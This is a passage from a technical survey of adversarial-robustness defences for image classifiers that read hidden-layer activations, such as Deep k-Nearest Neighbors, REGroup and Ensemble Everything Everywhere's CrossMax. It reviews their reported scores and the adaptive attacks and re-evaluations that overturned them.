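On a machine with four graphics cards, Yang and colleagues classified the whole CIFAR-10 test set in about 3 seconds with the TRADES classifier alone, 4 seconds with two modules drawn from fast-FACM, and 10 seconds with three drawn from the full FACM. The heads add little time because each is a single layer on activations that the classifier already computes. The autoencoders add more because the classifier has to run again on every reconstructed image. Building the full system takes 2.3 to 4.7 times as long as training the classifier alone.

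Attacks also take longer against FACM. PGD on the full test set of 10,000 images took 4.89 minutes instead of 0.74, and the ℓ∞ version of Carlini-Wagner took 71.25 minutes instead of 9.4. Yang and colleagues count this as an advantage for the defender, but PGD still takes only about 0.03 seconds per image, which would deter few attackers.

All of FACM's scores come from Yang and colleagues, and it is unclear whether anyone else has re-tested the system. RobustBench excludes randomised classifiers, so it can't list FACM in its present form. A version that always averaged all 2n modules using the decision module's weights would avoid that exclusion. Testing that version with AutoAttack would also separate the hidden layers' contribution from that of the random draw.

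## Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and REGroup: deciding from hidden-layer statistics

FACM trains a head on each hidden layer to predict a class from that layer's activations. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors and REGroup instead compare the input's activations with those of the training images, without using heads. Deep k-Nearest Neighbors finds the most similar training images at each layer, while REGroup compares the input with an average profile of each class. Neither changes the classifier's weights. Sun and colleagues' nearest-centre rule works in much the same way.

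### Counting neighbours at every layer

Papernot and McDaniel (2018), in *Deep k-Nearest Neighbors*, start from an ordinary trained network. They run the training images through it once and store the activations of every layer. For a new image, their method (DkNN for short) finds the k training images with the most similar activations at each layer and looks up their labels. It then counts, for each candidate class j, how many of these neighbours disagree:

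α(x, j) = Σ over layers of (number of neighbours whose label is not j)

A low count means that the training data support class j. How low it should be depends on the dataset, since even clean images may have mixed neighbours when the classes are hard to tell apart. DkNN therefore needs a calibration set, several hundred labelled images that the network did not train on. It computes α for each of them with its true label, and then compares the new image with them:

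pⱼ(x) = share of calibration images whose α is at least α(x, j)

The class with the largest p becomes the prediction, and that largest p is its credibility.

Suppose a network has three layers, k is 5, and an attacker has altered a picture of a cat so that the network's output is "truck". The calibration set has only ten images, with counts of 0, 0, 0, 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8 and 11. All the numbers are invented:

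| | Cat | Truck | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neighbours at layer 1 | 4 | 0 | 1 |
| Neighbours at layer 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Neighbours at layer 3 | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Disagreeing neighbours, α | 7 | 10 | 13 |
| Share of calibration images with at least this α | **0.2** | 0.1 | 0 |

DkNN answers "cat" with a credibility of 0.2. A clean picture of a cat with only one disagreeing neighbour would get 0.7.

Since p never rises as α rises, the class with the most neighbours over all layers wins, apart from ties. The calibration set affects only the credibility. If the attacker turned two of the "cat" neighbours at layer 2 into "truck" neighbours, "truck" would win by 7 to 6, again with a credibility of 0.2. Low credibility suggests that the image is unusual, but it doesn't show whether the correction worked.

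Papernot and McDaniel tested DkNN with 75 neighbours per layer on MNIST, on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and on GTSRB (traffic signs in 43 classes). Its clean accuracy was within 0.3 percentage points of the network's own on all three. The attacks below targeted only the network's output, and each cell gives the network's accuracy followed by DkNN's:

| Dataset | Budget for FGSM attacks | FGSM | Iterated FGSM | Carlini-Wagner |
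|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.25 | 27.1% → 54.9% | 0.7% → 16.8% | 0.7% → 94.4% |
| SVHN | 0.05 | 9.3% → 28.6% | 4.7% → 17.9% | 4.7% → 80.5% |
| GTSRB | 0.1 | 12.3% → 22.3% | 6.5% → 13.6% | 3.0% → 74.5% |

Deep k-Nearest Neighbors (DkNN) recovers the correct label for most Carlini-Wagner images, which lie just past the decision boundary, but for few images made with iterated FGSM, a close relative of PGD. So even a grey-box attacker usually succeeds by using the whole perturbation budget. This test is harder than the usual one on CIFAR-10 because its budgets are larger than 8/255.

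Papernot and McDaniel emphasize credibility more than correction. On traffic signs, DkNN gave most attacked images a credibility below 0.5, while the network's softmax often assigned a wrong class a probability above 0.9 under the two FGSM attacks. A system could refuse to answer when credibility is low.

### Attacking the neighbours

DkNN is hard to attack directly using gradients because a tiny change to the image usually leaves every neighbour in place, so the neighbour count has a gradient of zero almost everywhere. Papernot and McDaniel worked around this with a guide image, the training image from another class whose first-layer activations are closest to the input's. Their attack moves the input's first-layer activations towards the guide's, in the hope that the activations in later layers will also move closer. It succeeded on 19.6% of MNIST images at a perturbation budget of 0.3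 and on 70.0% of SVHN images at 0.1. They point out that many of the altered images had become ambiguous to people too.

This attack is stricter than it needs to be, because DkNN can be fooled without an exact match to any one image. Sitawarin and Wagner (2019), in *On the Robustness of Deep K-Nearest Neighbors*, replaced the count with a smooth approximation. They choose m training images xᵢ from the wrong class and minimise

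Σᵢ Σ_λ σ(‖f_λ(xᵢ) − f_λ(x + δ)‖ − η_λ)

Here f_λ gives the activations at layer λ, and η_λ is the typical distance from an image to its k-th neighbour at that layer. The sigmoid σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, so a term is close to 0 when xᵢ is near enough to count as a neighbour and close to 1 when it is too far away. Unlike a count of neighbours, this sum has a useful gradient.

Here are their results on MNIST. The last two rows use perturbations of about the same ℓ2 size:

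| Attack on DkNN | Accuracy | Mean credibility of successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Guide image, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 88.91% | 0.08 |
| Smooth count, ℓ∞ budget 0.2 | 17.44% | 0.10 |
| Guide image, ℓ2 size about 3.4 | 50.04% | 0.14 |
| Smooth count, ℓ2 size about 3.4 | 0.59% | 0.38 |

The new attack, with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.3, reduced DkNN's accuracy to zero, from 98.83% without an attack. Most of DkNN's apparent robustness had come from testing it against a weak attack.

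Sitawarin and Wagner also show the neighbours of one attacked digit, a six that DkNN labels "five". At the first layer most of the neighbours are still sixes, but at the later layers most are fives, and at the last layer nearly all are. DkNN uses 75 neighbours from each of the network's four layers, so an attack can succeed even if all 75 first-layer neighbours have the correct label, because the other three layers supply 225 of the 300 votes.

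Rejecting inputs with low credibility helps, but a threshold of 0.1 lowers accuracy on clean MNIST digits to 91.15%, which is poor for such an easy dataset. That threshold still accepts 28% of the adversarial examples at a budget of 0.2 and 43% at 0.3, even though the attack was not designed to raise credibility.

In a follow-up, Sitawarin and Wagner (2020), in *Minimum-Norm Adversarial Examples on KNN and KNN-Based Models*, measured how large a perturbation each classifier can withstand. They strengthened the attack by updating the chosen training images as the input moves, pushing away from images of the right class, and also starting some runs from nearby images of wrong classes. These are the mean ℓ2 sizes that fooled each classifier on 100 MNIST digits, with Carlini-Wagner as the attack on the two plain networks:

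| Classifier | Clean accuracy | Mean perturbation needed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 98.78% | 1.40 |
| DkNN on that network | 98.77% | 1.75 |
| Nearest neighbours on its last hidden layer only | 99.10% | 1.52 |
| Nearest neighbours on raw pixels | 96.71% | 2.19 |
| Adversarially trained network | 96.47% | 2.83 |
| DkNN on the adversarially trained network | 97.73% | 2.46 |
| Nearest neighbours on its last hidden layer only | 98.71% | 2.30 |

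DkNN increases the perturbation needed to fool the ordinary network by about 25%, while adversarial training doubles it. A nearest-neighbour search on the raw pixels, with no network, also withstands larger perturbations than DkNN, which casts doubt on the idea that hidden layers supply the robustness. The result might differ on colour photographs, where distances between raw pixels are a poor guide to the class.

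Adding nearest neighbours to the adversarially trained network made it more accurate on clean digits but easier to attack. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019), which proposed the single-layer version, had predicted the gain in accuracy. A robust network's output changes only gradually, which makes it hard to separate similar images from different classes. A nearest-neighbour vote can change abruptly between such images, but an attacker can exploit an abrupt change that lies close to an image.

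Credibility was harder to fool than the vote. Sitawarin and Wagner needed a mean perturbation of 3.39 to fool DkNN with a credibility of at least 0.275, and 4.03 to reach the maximum credibility of 1. Changes of this size are clearly visible and begin to make the image look like the wrong digit. Sitawarin and Wagner consider credibility a potentially good filter for ℓ2 attacks on MNIST, but warn that a better attack may defeat it.

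### REGroup: a profile for each class at each layer

DkNN has to store and search the activations of the whole training set. *REGroup* (Tiwari, Madan and colleagues, 2020) stores only two short profiles per class and layer, which makes the approach practical for ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

A convolutional layer produces a set of feature maps, each showing where one learned pattern occurs in the image. REGroup takes the values in each map before the nonlinear function sets the negative ones to zero. It adds up the positive values and, separately, the sizes of the negative ones. It then divides each map's positive sum by the total of the positive sums across the layer, and does the same for the negative sums. If a layer has three maps with positive sums of 6, 3 and 1, its positive distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1).

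To build a class profile, Tiwari and colleagues average these distributions over 50 training images of the class that the network labels correctly, giving more weight to images it classifies more confidently. For a new image, REGroup computes the KL divergence between each class profile and the image's distribution, then ranks the classes from smallest divergence to largest. Each layer has two rankings, one from the positive values and one from the negative values. The negative values sometimes identify the right class better than the positive ones do.

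REGroup combines the rankings with a Borda count, a voting rule that gives each class one point for every class ranked below it, so first place among M classes earns M − 1 points. It then predicts the class with the most points across all rankings.

The next table shows a vote with four classes and three layers, using one ranking per layer for simplicity. An attack on a picture of a cat has strongly disturbed layer C. Each cell gives an invented divergence, followed by the points it earns:

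| Class | Layer A | Layer B | Layer C | Sum of divergences | Total points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.2 (3) | 0.3 (3) | 3.0 (1) | 3.5 | **7** |
| Truck | 0.5 (1) | 0.4 (2) | 0.1 (3) | **1.0** | 6 |
| Dog | 0.3 (2) | 0.6 (1) | 1.5 (2) | 2.4 | 5 |
| Frog | 0.9 (0) | 0.8 (0) | 3.5 (0) | 5.2 | 0 |

Because REGroup uses ranks, "cat" wins. If it instead added up the divergences and chose the smallest sum, layer C alone would make "truck" the answer. Even if layer C's divergence for "cat" rose from 3.0 to 3.4 million, "cat" could lose only one more point, for falling behind "frog", and would then tie with "truck". Any defence that pools raw scores across layers, such as the logits in Ensemble Everything Everywhere, needs similar protection against one extreme layer.

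A Borda count ignores how extreme a layer's scores are, but this protection weakens as the number of classes grows, because a single layer can decide the result by ranking the right class very low. Suppose that on ImageNet nine rankings put the right class first and a wrong class second, which gives the right class a lead of nine points. If a tenth ranking puts the wrong class first and the right one 500th, the wrong class gains 499 points on the right one and wins. In a simple vote for each ranking's first choice, the right class would have won nine to one.

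### REGroup on ImageNet

Tiwari and colleagues used the last five layers of ResNet-50 and VGG-19, because earlier layers can't separate 1,000 classes well enough. They kept only layers that could each reach at least 75% accuracy on their own on clean images the network had labelled correctly. Lowering this threshold to 50% would have greatly reduced accuracy on clean images.

Their main tests start from images that the network labels correctly and count only the attacks that fooled its softmax output. The undefended network's accuracy under every attack is therefore 0% by construction. These are REGroup's scores:

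| Attack | ResNet-50 | VGG-19 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88% | 76% |
| PGD, budget 4/255 | 48% | 46% |
| DeepFool, ℓ2 | 61% | 55% |
| Carlini-Wagner, ℓ2 | 40% | 38% |
| PGD until the network is 90% confident, no fixed budget | 21% | 19% |
| SPSA (gradient-free) | 71% | 58% |
| Boundary (gradient-free) | 50% | 50% |
| Spatial: small shifts and rotations (gradient-free) | 36% | 30% |

The late layers evidently keep some information about the correct class that the softmax output loses. But recovery depends on how far the attack goes. When PGD continues until the network is confident in the wrong class, REGroup recovers the correct class for only about a fifth of the images.

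The first row shows results on clean images, where REGroup mislabels 12% of the images that ResNet-50 gets right and 24% of those VGG-19 gets right. On the full ImageNet validation set, REGroup lowers ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 76% to 66%. It also increases the time per image on a graphics card from 0.02 to 0.13 seconds.

REGroup's accuracy was 22% under PGD at 16/255 on the full validation set. Tiwari and colleagues compare this with published results for other defences, including 45% for an adversarially trained ResNet-152, whose clean accuracy was 63%. REGroup needs no retraining, which saves a lot of computation on ImageNet. But its accuracy under attack was about half that of the ResNet-152, even though the attack didn't take REGroup into account.

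Every reported attack tried to change the softmax output, not the ranking, and Tiwari and colleagues then checked whether the ranking still gave the right class. This matters most for the gradient-free results, which they offer as evidence that REGroup doesn't mask gradients. A gradient-free attack can expose masking only if it queries the defended system. These attacks queried the ordinary network, whose gradients already worked well, so the 71% under SPSA shows only that the ranking still gives the right class for most perturbations built to change the softmax output.

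An attack on the ranking would be simple to write down. The divergences are smooth functions of the activations, and only the sorting step blocks the gradient. With D꜀ as the divergence for class c, the attacker could approximate the rank of the true class y as

rank(y) ≈ 1 + Σ over c ≠ y of σ(D_y − D꜀)

Sitawarin and Wagner used the same trick on DkNN. An attacker could target the Borda count by raising the true class's approximate rank number and lowering a wrong class's, summed over the ten rankings. All ten rankings come from layers near the output, which an ordinary attack already disturbs heavily. It would be surprising if 48% survived this attack, but Tiwari and colleagues didn't test it.

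### Deep Latent Defence: neighbours in a learned space

Zizzo, Hankin and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Latent Defence*, combined a DkNN-style check with adversarial training. They train small encoders that compress the activations of the first two or three layers into 10 numbers for MNIST and 100 for SVHN. Part of the training loss pulls two images of the same class together and pushes images of different classes at least a distance of 1 apart. For two images at distance d, the loss is

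½d² if the classes match, or ½·max(0, 1 − d)² if they differ

This makes distances in the compressed space more meaningful than distances between raw activations. The system then finds the ten nearest training images in each encoder's space and counts those whose labels differ from the network's prediction. If the total exceeds a threshold, the system flags the input. It doesn't propose a different class, so its "robustness" score counts an attacked image as a success if the network labels it correctly or the system flags it.

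For their adaptive attack, Zizzo and colleagues first run PGD until the network's label is wrong. They then push the image's compressed activations towards the average for that wrong class while keeping the label wrong:

| Dataset and attack | Network alone | Correct or flagged | Share of the network's errors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, PGD | 91.20% | 97.56% | 72% |
| MNIST, adaptive | 92.65% | 95.62% | 40% |
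| SVHN, PGD | 22.59% | 79.69% | 74% |
| SVHN, adaptive | 28.89% | 51.32% | 32% |

The last column follows from the other two. The adaptive attack more than halved the detection rate on SVHN, where the detector also flags 10% of clean images. On MNIST, nearly all of the protection comes from adversarial training. The adversarially trained network keeps more than 90% accuracy at a budget of 0.3, while DkNN on an ordinary network fell to zero at the same budget.

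Even these scores are probably too high. An attack that aims for the class average, like one that aims for a guide image, tries to meet a stricter condition than the detector checks. The attacker needs only enough neighbours with the wrong label to stay below the threshold. An attack using Sitawarin and Wagner's smooth count would target that directly.

### Excluding the predicted class

A detector can also help with correction, because a flagged label is probably wrong and leaves one class fewer to consider. Wang, Miller and Kesidis (2022), in *Anomaly Detection of Adversarial Examples using Class-conditional Generative Adversarial Networks*, build this into their method. A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of a generator that produces artificial images and a discriminator that learns to tell them from real ones. In the version they use, the discriminator also estimates the class.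 For an image x that the classifier labels ĉ, the detection score is

S(x) = log D(x) + log p(ĉ | x)

D(x) is the discriminator's probability that the image is real, and p(ĉ | x) is the probability it assigns to the classifier's label, ĉ. If the score is too low, the system flags the image and returns the discriminator's most probable class other than ĉ. For example, if the classifier's label is "dog" and the discriminator assigns 0.40 to "dog", 0.38 to "cat" and 0.22 to "frog", the system relabels a flagged image as "cat".

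On CIFAR-10, this corrected 84.23% of detected Carlini-Wagner images that had been misclassified with at least 90% confidence. Without the exclusion, the figure was 82.66%. The gain is small, most likely because the detector tends to flag images for which the discriminator already assigns ĉ a low probability. These percentages leave out attacks that the detector missed, so the system must correct a smaller share of all attacked images.

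Wang and colleagues ran a white-box attack on the detector, but not on the correction. With no limit on the perturbation, the attack fooled both the classifier and the detector on every image. Fooling both took larger perturbations and more steps than fooling the classifier alone. The printed attack loss appears to have a sign error, since minimising it would make the discriminator more likely to flag an image. The attack worked, so the code presumably has the right sign.

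### Which layers keep the right class

Wang and colleagues also studied how evidence of the right class changes with depth, by plotting activations from several layers of a CIFAR-10 ResNet for clean cats, clean dogs, and cats that an attack had caused the network to classify as dogs. At the first convolutional layer, the attacked cats were among the clean cats. By the eleventh, they lay between the two classes, and just before the output, some were very close to the clean dogs. Zizzo and colleagues saw a similar pattern. On SVHN, their first-layer encoder alone caught Carlini-Wagner images amounting to 94.06% of the test set, and adding the second encoder raised this only to 96.17%. However, the second encoder could add only images the first had missed, so the increase doesn't measure how many it would catch alone.

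Pixels worked better than even early hidden layers. When Wang and colleagues trained their GAN on first-layer activations instead of images, correction of the high-confidence attacks fell from 84.23% to 78.74%, and detection also got slightly worse. Nearest neighbours also did well on raw MNIST pixels. These results suggest that the classifier's hidden layers may not be the best place to look for the right class. A separate network that works from the image can learn its own features, which an attack on the original classifier isn't designed to disturb.

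A classifier's hidden layers already largely separate the classes, so a simple rule such as a neighbour count or a class profile can be enough to identify the class. But an attack on the output most disturbs the late layers, which separate the classes best.

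## Ensemble Everything Everywhere: pooling predictions from many layers

An attack on the output disturbs early layers least, but late layers separate the classes best. A designer can use both by attaching classifiers to many layers and pooling their predictions. *Self-Ensembling Vision Transformer (SEViT) for Robust Medical Image Classification* (Almalik, Yaqub and Nandakumar, 2022) uses a simple vote, while *Ensemble everything everywhere* (Fort and Lakshminarayanan, 2024) uses a more elaborate rule. For a few months, the latter defence seemed to match the best adversarially trained networks without any adversarial training.

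### SEViT: a vote among early blocks

A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and passes a list of numbers for each patch, called a patch token, through a series of blocks. Another list, the class token, collects information from all the patches, and the ordinary classifier uses only its final version. Almalik and colleagues found that attacks changed the tokens much less in the first blocks than in the last ones. They trained a small classifier on the patch tokens of each of the first five blocks, then took a majority vote among these five classifiers and the ordinary one.

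SEViT was tested on two yes-or-no tasks: finding tuberculosis in chest X-rays and diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. AutoPGD with a budget of 0.03, close to 8/255, reduced the ordinary transformer's accuracy on the retina photographs to 0%, while SEViT scored 79.03%. On the X-rays, a version of SEViT that used four of the five early classifiers, chosen at random, scored 87.30% under the same attack. Accuracy on unattacked images fell from 96.38% to 94.64% on the X-rays and from 97.64% to 85.62% on the retina photographs.

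Tasks with two classes are the easiest to correct, because there is only one alternative to a wrong label. The attacks were also all grey-box; Almalik and colleagues left white-box attacks to later work. When they increased AutoPGD's budget from 0.003 to 0.03 on the retina photographs, SEViT's accuracy rose from 77.36% to 79.03%, so the perturbations evidently had little effect on the early classifiers. A successor, *SEDA* (2023), adds adversarial training and defensive distillation, which trains a network on the class probabilities that another network produces.

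### Several resolutions at once

Fort and Lakshminarayanan wanted a defence that would withstand white-box attacks on ordinary photographs. In *Solving adversarial attacks in computer vision as a baby version of general AI alignment* (2024), Fort objects that adversarial training only patches a network's mistakes one at a time. According to the post, the new defence needs between a hundredth and a thousandth of the compute previously required for comparable robustness.

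The defence begins by changing the input. For each resolution dᵢ it makes a copy of the image x:

xᵢ = upscale(downscale(x, dᵢ) + noise) + noise

On CIFAR images the resolutions are 32×32, 16×16, 8×8 and 4×4. The defence also randomly shifts each copy by up to three pixels and makes small random changes to its contrast and colour. It then stacks the four copies, so the network receives 12 colour channels instead of three and classifies all the copies together. Fort and Lakshminarayanan took the idea from the small involuntary movements of the human eye, which show the brain many slightly different views of the same object.

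Downscaling removes some perturbations. Each value in the 4×4 copy is roughly an average over 64 original pixels, so a perturbation that alternates between +8 and −8 from pixel to pixel averages out to nearly zero. Only perturbations that are smooth over larger areas affect this copy. But the full-resolution copy still contains the fine pattern, and the network may still respond to it. The added noise is also several times larger than the perturbation budget, which makes a single gradient less useful to the attacker.

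To build the classifier, Fort and Lakshminarayanan took a ResNet152 trained on ImageNet, replaced its first and last layers, and trained the whole network further on CIFAR. They then froze it and trained a linear head on each hidden layer, much as FACM does.

The learning rate, which sets how far each training step changes the weights, was critical for robustness. Networks trained with a higher rate could be just as accurate on clean images but weren't robust. Boytsov and colleagues also used a very low learning rate, for at most one pass through the data, to produce the denoising front ends that masked gradients so well. The similarity doesn't prove that this defence masks gradients, but it is a reason to check.

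### Does fooling one layer fool the others?

Pooling predictions depends on the layers making different mistakes. Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested whether they do on a ResNet152 with a CIFAR-10 head on each layer, first attacking the final classifier with a perturbation of size 8/255. The heads kept most of their accuracy except in the last few layers, and the probability of the attacker's chosen class rose only there. This agrees with Sun and colleagues' finding that middle layers often keep the right class when an attack targets the output.

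In a second test, they attacked the head on one hidden layer at a time, using 512 images, and measured the accuracy of all the others. The attacked head's accuracy fell to zero. Heads on nearby layers also lost accuracy, but distant ones were mostly unaffected, so an attack on an early layer did not generally fool the middle or late layers. Fort and Lakshminarayanan describe a rough split into early, middle and late layers and call the effect "adversarial layer de-correlation".

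Later layers can recover from an attack on an early one, which is surprising because they compute everything from its activations. An attack on a linear head may only need to move the activations in a few directions that matter to that head, and later layers may make little use of them. Yu and colleagues saw the opposite in *LAFEAT*, where attacking a hidden layer of a WideResNet also made the final label wrong. Both results can be right because the experiments used different networks, but if they are, this de-correlation between layers under attack is not a general property of hidden layers.

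More importantly, a white-box attacker can target all the heads at once, and the difficulty of doing so is hard to judge from attacks on single heads. Fort and Lakshminarayanan's other tests give some evidence. Although the layers respond differently to separate attacks, when the logits of all the heads were averaged, robust accuracy disappeared at a budget of around 3/255. That is less than half the usual budget and about the same as for the last layer alone.

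### CrossMax, a rule for combining logits

Fort and Lakshminarayanan attribute this to averaging. An attacker can target one layer and raise the logit of a wrong class until it dominates the mean. They drew their alternative from the Vickrey auction, where the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so an exaggerated bid doesn't raise the price.

CrossMax, the paper's pooling rule, first subtracts each layer's highest logit from all of that layer's logits, so the layer's top class scores 0 and the others score below 0. For each class, it then subtracts the class's highest score across layers from its score at every layer. Finally, it takes each class's median score across layers and predicts the class with the highest median.

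Here is an example with invented logits from three layers for a picture of a cat. An attack has pushed the first layer strongly towards "dog":

| Step | Cat | Dog | Car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits from layers 1, 2 and 3 | 2, 5, 4 | 12, 3, 3 | 0, 1, −2 |
| Plain mean | 3.67 | **6.00** | −0.33 |
| After subtracting each layer's maximum | −10, 0, 0 | 0, −2, −1 | −12, −4, −6 |
| After subtracting each class's maximum | −10, 0, 0 | 0, −2, −1 | −8, 0, −2 |
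| Median | **0** | −1 | −2 |

The mean picks "dog" and CrossMax picks "cat". Raising the first layer's logit for "dog" from 12 to 1,000 wouldn't change the medians. To make CrossMax pick "dog", the attacker has to make a second layer favor "dog" too. For example, if the third layer's logits were (3, 4, −2) instead, "dog" would have a median of 0 and "cat" a median of −1.

"Cat" would have won this example without the second subtraction, which only moves "car" from −6 to −2. Fort and Lakshminarayanan introduced that step to reward classes that do consistently well across layers, but it also rewards classes that do consistently badly. If every layer scored "car" exactly six points below its highest-scoring class, the second subtraction would turn all of the "car" scores into 0, and "car" would tie with "cat" even if it scored lowest in every layer. Exact ties like this should be rare with real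 logits, and the defence's clean accuracy of about 90% on CIFAR-10 shows that the step does little damage on ordinary images.

The median suits an ensemble of equally good networks, but the early heads of a single network are much weaker than the later ones, so Fort and Lakshminarayanan combine its layers using the k-th highest score instead, with k = 3 in the released code. This gives less protection than a median when there are many layers, because a class reaches the top score of 0 once three layers rank it first. If four of seven layers rank "cat" first and the other three rank "dog" first, both classes score 0.

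With CrossMax, an ensemble of ten separately trained ResNet-18 networks classified 22% of CIFAR-10 images correctly under an attack budget of 4/255. The score was 4% with no subtraction or with the first subtraction alone, and 0% with the second subtraction alone or with the two in reverse order. The improvement therefore required both subtractions in the original order. CrossMax may have made the networks harder to fool, or it may only have made successful perturbations harder for the attack to find.

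### The claimed scores

Fort and Lakshminarayanan tested the defence with the version of AutoAttack meant for randomised systems, at 8/255. They applied CrossMax to the layers of one network (a "self-ensemble"), to three copies of a network saved near the end of training, and to three self-ensembles from separate training runs. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack:

| System | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
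|---|---|---|
| Multi-resolution input only | 89.17% → 41.44% | 65.70% → 25.00% |
| Self-ensemble of layers | 87.14% → 53.12% | 65.71% → 46.29% |
| Three saved copies, output layers only | 91.06% → 67.97% | 66.63% → 47.66% |
| Three self-ensembles | 90.20% → 71.88% | 67.71% → 48.16% |
| Three self-ensembles, light adversarial training | 87.00% → 78.13% | 61.17% → 51.28% |

The best scores on the RobustBench leaderboard at the time were 73.71% for CIFAR-10 and 42.67% for CIFAR-100. Without adversarial training, the defence came close to the CIFAR-10 record and beat the CIFAR-100 record. After a few passes of training on FGSM examples, it beat both.

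In the table, the hidden layers help a single network a lot, especially on CIFAR-100. But they add little when three saved copies of the network are combined, since three copies that use only their output layers do nearly as well as three self-ensembles. The difference is 3.91 points on CIFAR-10, or five of the 128 test images, and half a point on CIFAR-100.

The saved copies come from the last three passes of one training run, so they should be nearly the same network and share most of their adversarial examples. Yet combining them raised CIFAR-10 accuracy under attack from 41.44% to 67.97%, which Fort and Lakshminarayanan call somewhat surprising. Such a large gain from near-duplicates is easier to explain if CrossMax was interfering with the attack.

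The 71.88% also comes from only 128 images, so its margin of error is about eight points in either direction, which is too wide to rank the top few systems. The CIFAR-100 results for self-ensembles are somewhat more reliable because they come from 512 images.

It is less clear how to count a success when the defence is randomised. The paper also reports the accuracy remaining after each of AutoAttack's two stages, which is lower than the headline accuracy. For three self-ensembles on CIFAR-100, without adversarial training, 37.32% of images were still classified correctly after the second stage, compared with the headline 48.16%. The headline figure is probably higher because it comes from running the finished adversarial images through the defence again, where new noise restores some correct labels. By the lower figure, the system would have been below the 42.67% record. The headline figure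 is the accuracy against an attacker who gets a single try, and accuracy against one who can try repeatedly would be closer to the lower figure.

The choice of attack mattered too. Boytsov and colleagues point out that the randomised version of AutoAttack contains only gradient attacks. It leaves out the query-only Square attack, which is meant to catch defences with misleading gradients.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan looked for gradient masking by removing parts of CrossMax from a CIFAR-100 self-ensemble with light adversarial training. Accuracy under attack was 57.81% with full CrossMax and 40.62% with a plain mean. They reasoned that if CrossMax had been masking gradients, removing it would have lowered accuracy much more. But the random noise in the input can mask gradients with either rule. They also attacked each version separately, without testing the perturbations made for one version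 on the other.

The same experiment shows how noisy these measurements are. A plain mean scored 40.62%, and a mean taken after CrossMax's first subtraction scored 48.44%. That subtraction lowers all of a layer's logits by the same amount, so it can't change which class has the highest mean. The two versions are therefore the same classifier, and the gap of nearly eight points must be due to chance.

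Fort and Lakshminarayanan also argued for the defence on the grounds that attacks on it change images in ways that make sense to people. When they let attacks change pixel values by up to 128/255, one turned a pear into two apples by drawing an edge down the middle, and another turned a cloud into a snowy mountain. Attacks on ordinary networks produce changes that look like noise. They propose that a model whose adversarial examples usually look meaningful will also be robust.

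### Testing the defence with a different combining rule

Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues re-evaluated the defence. They posted their first version in November 2024 as *Gradient Masking All-at-Once* (Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues, 2024) and a corrected version in 2025. Before building their own attack, they ran two existing checks on the original tests.

The first check plotted the loss on a plane around an image. One axis of the plane led to an adversarial example, and the other was a random direction at right angles to it. The surface was full of sharp spikes, so an attack that follows the gradient of a single run has little chance of crossing it. Fixing the random choices so that every run used the same noise made the surface much smoother but left a large dip in which an attack could get stuck. Averaging the loss over many runs also smoothed the overall shape and left only small spikes.

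The second check, a unit test for the attack, replaces the classifier's last layer with one trained so that every image must have an adversarial example nearby. A sound attack should then succeed on every image. The attack from the original evaluation succeeded on only 60%, so its failure on an image doesn't show that the classifier is robust there.

Zhang and colleagues then trained the defence with the released code and attacked 100 test images at 8/255. The first five rows below come from their first version and the last from the corrected one:

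| Attack | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.9% | 64.1% |
| AutoAttack | 61.8% | 47.9% |
| PGD, 500 steps | 54.0% | 34.6% |
| PGD on a copy with a plain mean, transferred | 32.6% | 22.2% |
| The same with EoT | 27.5% | 19.5% |
| Corrected attack, final result | about 11% | about 14% |

Ordinary PGD with 500 steps already did better than AutoAttack, probably because a long run averages out some of the randomness, as in Gao and colleagues' attacks.

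The largest improvement to the attack on CIFAR-10 came from changing the combining rule. Zhang and colleagues made a copy of the defence with the same layers and heads but a plain mean in place of CrossMax. They computed perturbations on the copy, without using CrossMax's gradients, and tested them on the real defence. This reduced CIFAR-10 accuracy from 54.0% to 32.6%. These perturbations worked much better than those designed for CrossMax itself, which shows that CrossMax was masking gradients. If CrossMax had made the network robust, they should have worked worse.

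The arithmetic of CrossMax suggests how this happens, because raising a class's logit in one layer can lower that class's final score. Suppose all three layers favour "cat", and the logit for "dog" is lower by 5, 3 and 4. The first subtraction gives "dog" scores of −5, −3 and −4. The second turns them into −2, 0 and −1, with a median of −1. Now suppose an attacker raises the second layer's logit for "dog" by 2. The scores become −5, −1 and −4 after the first subtraction and −4, 0 and −3 after the second. The median falls to −3, even though the second layer is now closer to favouring "dog".

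The score for "cat" doesn't help the attacker either, because it stays at exactly 0 as long as two of the three layers rank "cat" first. With a plain mean, raising the logit for "dog" at any layer raises the average for "dog", so the gradient is useful to the attacker from the start.

Perturbations from the copy don't always transfer. In the table of logits above, one extreme layer was enough to fool the mean but not CrossMax, and an attack on the copy can likewise fool only the copy. A perturbation transfers when it changes the predictions of enough layers, and the results suggest that this is usually possible within the budget. Attackers applied the same idea when they used smooth substitutes against DkNN and MeanSparse.

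EoT lowered accuracy by another five points on CIFAR-10 and about three on CIFAR-100. The corrected attack then lowered it to about 11% on CIFAR-10 and 14% on CIFAR-100. The CIFAR-10 network, which had scored 61.8% under AutoAttack, was now about as accurate as random guessing among ten classes. The CIFAR-100 network still did better than the 1% expected from guessing.

These final figures are also imprecise, because they come from only 100 images. A result of 11% is compatible with a true value between about 6% and 19%, and 14% with one between about 9% and 22%. Both ranges are still far below the AutoAttack scores, so the original evaluation badly overstated the defence's robustness.

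Zhang and colleagues also reject the argument that meaningful-looking attacks show the defence is robust. Robust networks often have gradients that look like the target class, but such gradients don't prove that a network is robust, since this defence has them and little robustness. Zhang and colleagues still consider the multi-resolution input useful for visualising what a network has learned and for generating images.

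### The bug and the reply

The first version of the re-evaluation had reported even lower accuracy, 3.5% on CIFAR-10 and 0.3% on CIFAR-100. Its attack added two stages after EoT. The first continued the attack on the real defence for a few more steps, starting from the transferred perturbation, and the second repeated this several times. Fort (2025), in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, found a bug in how the code did this.

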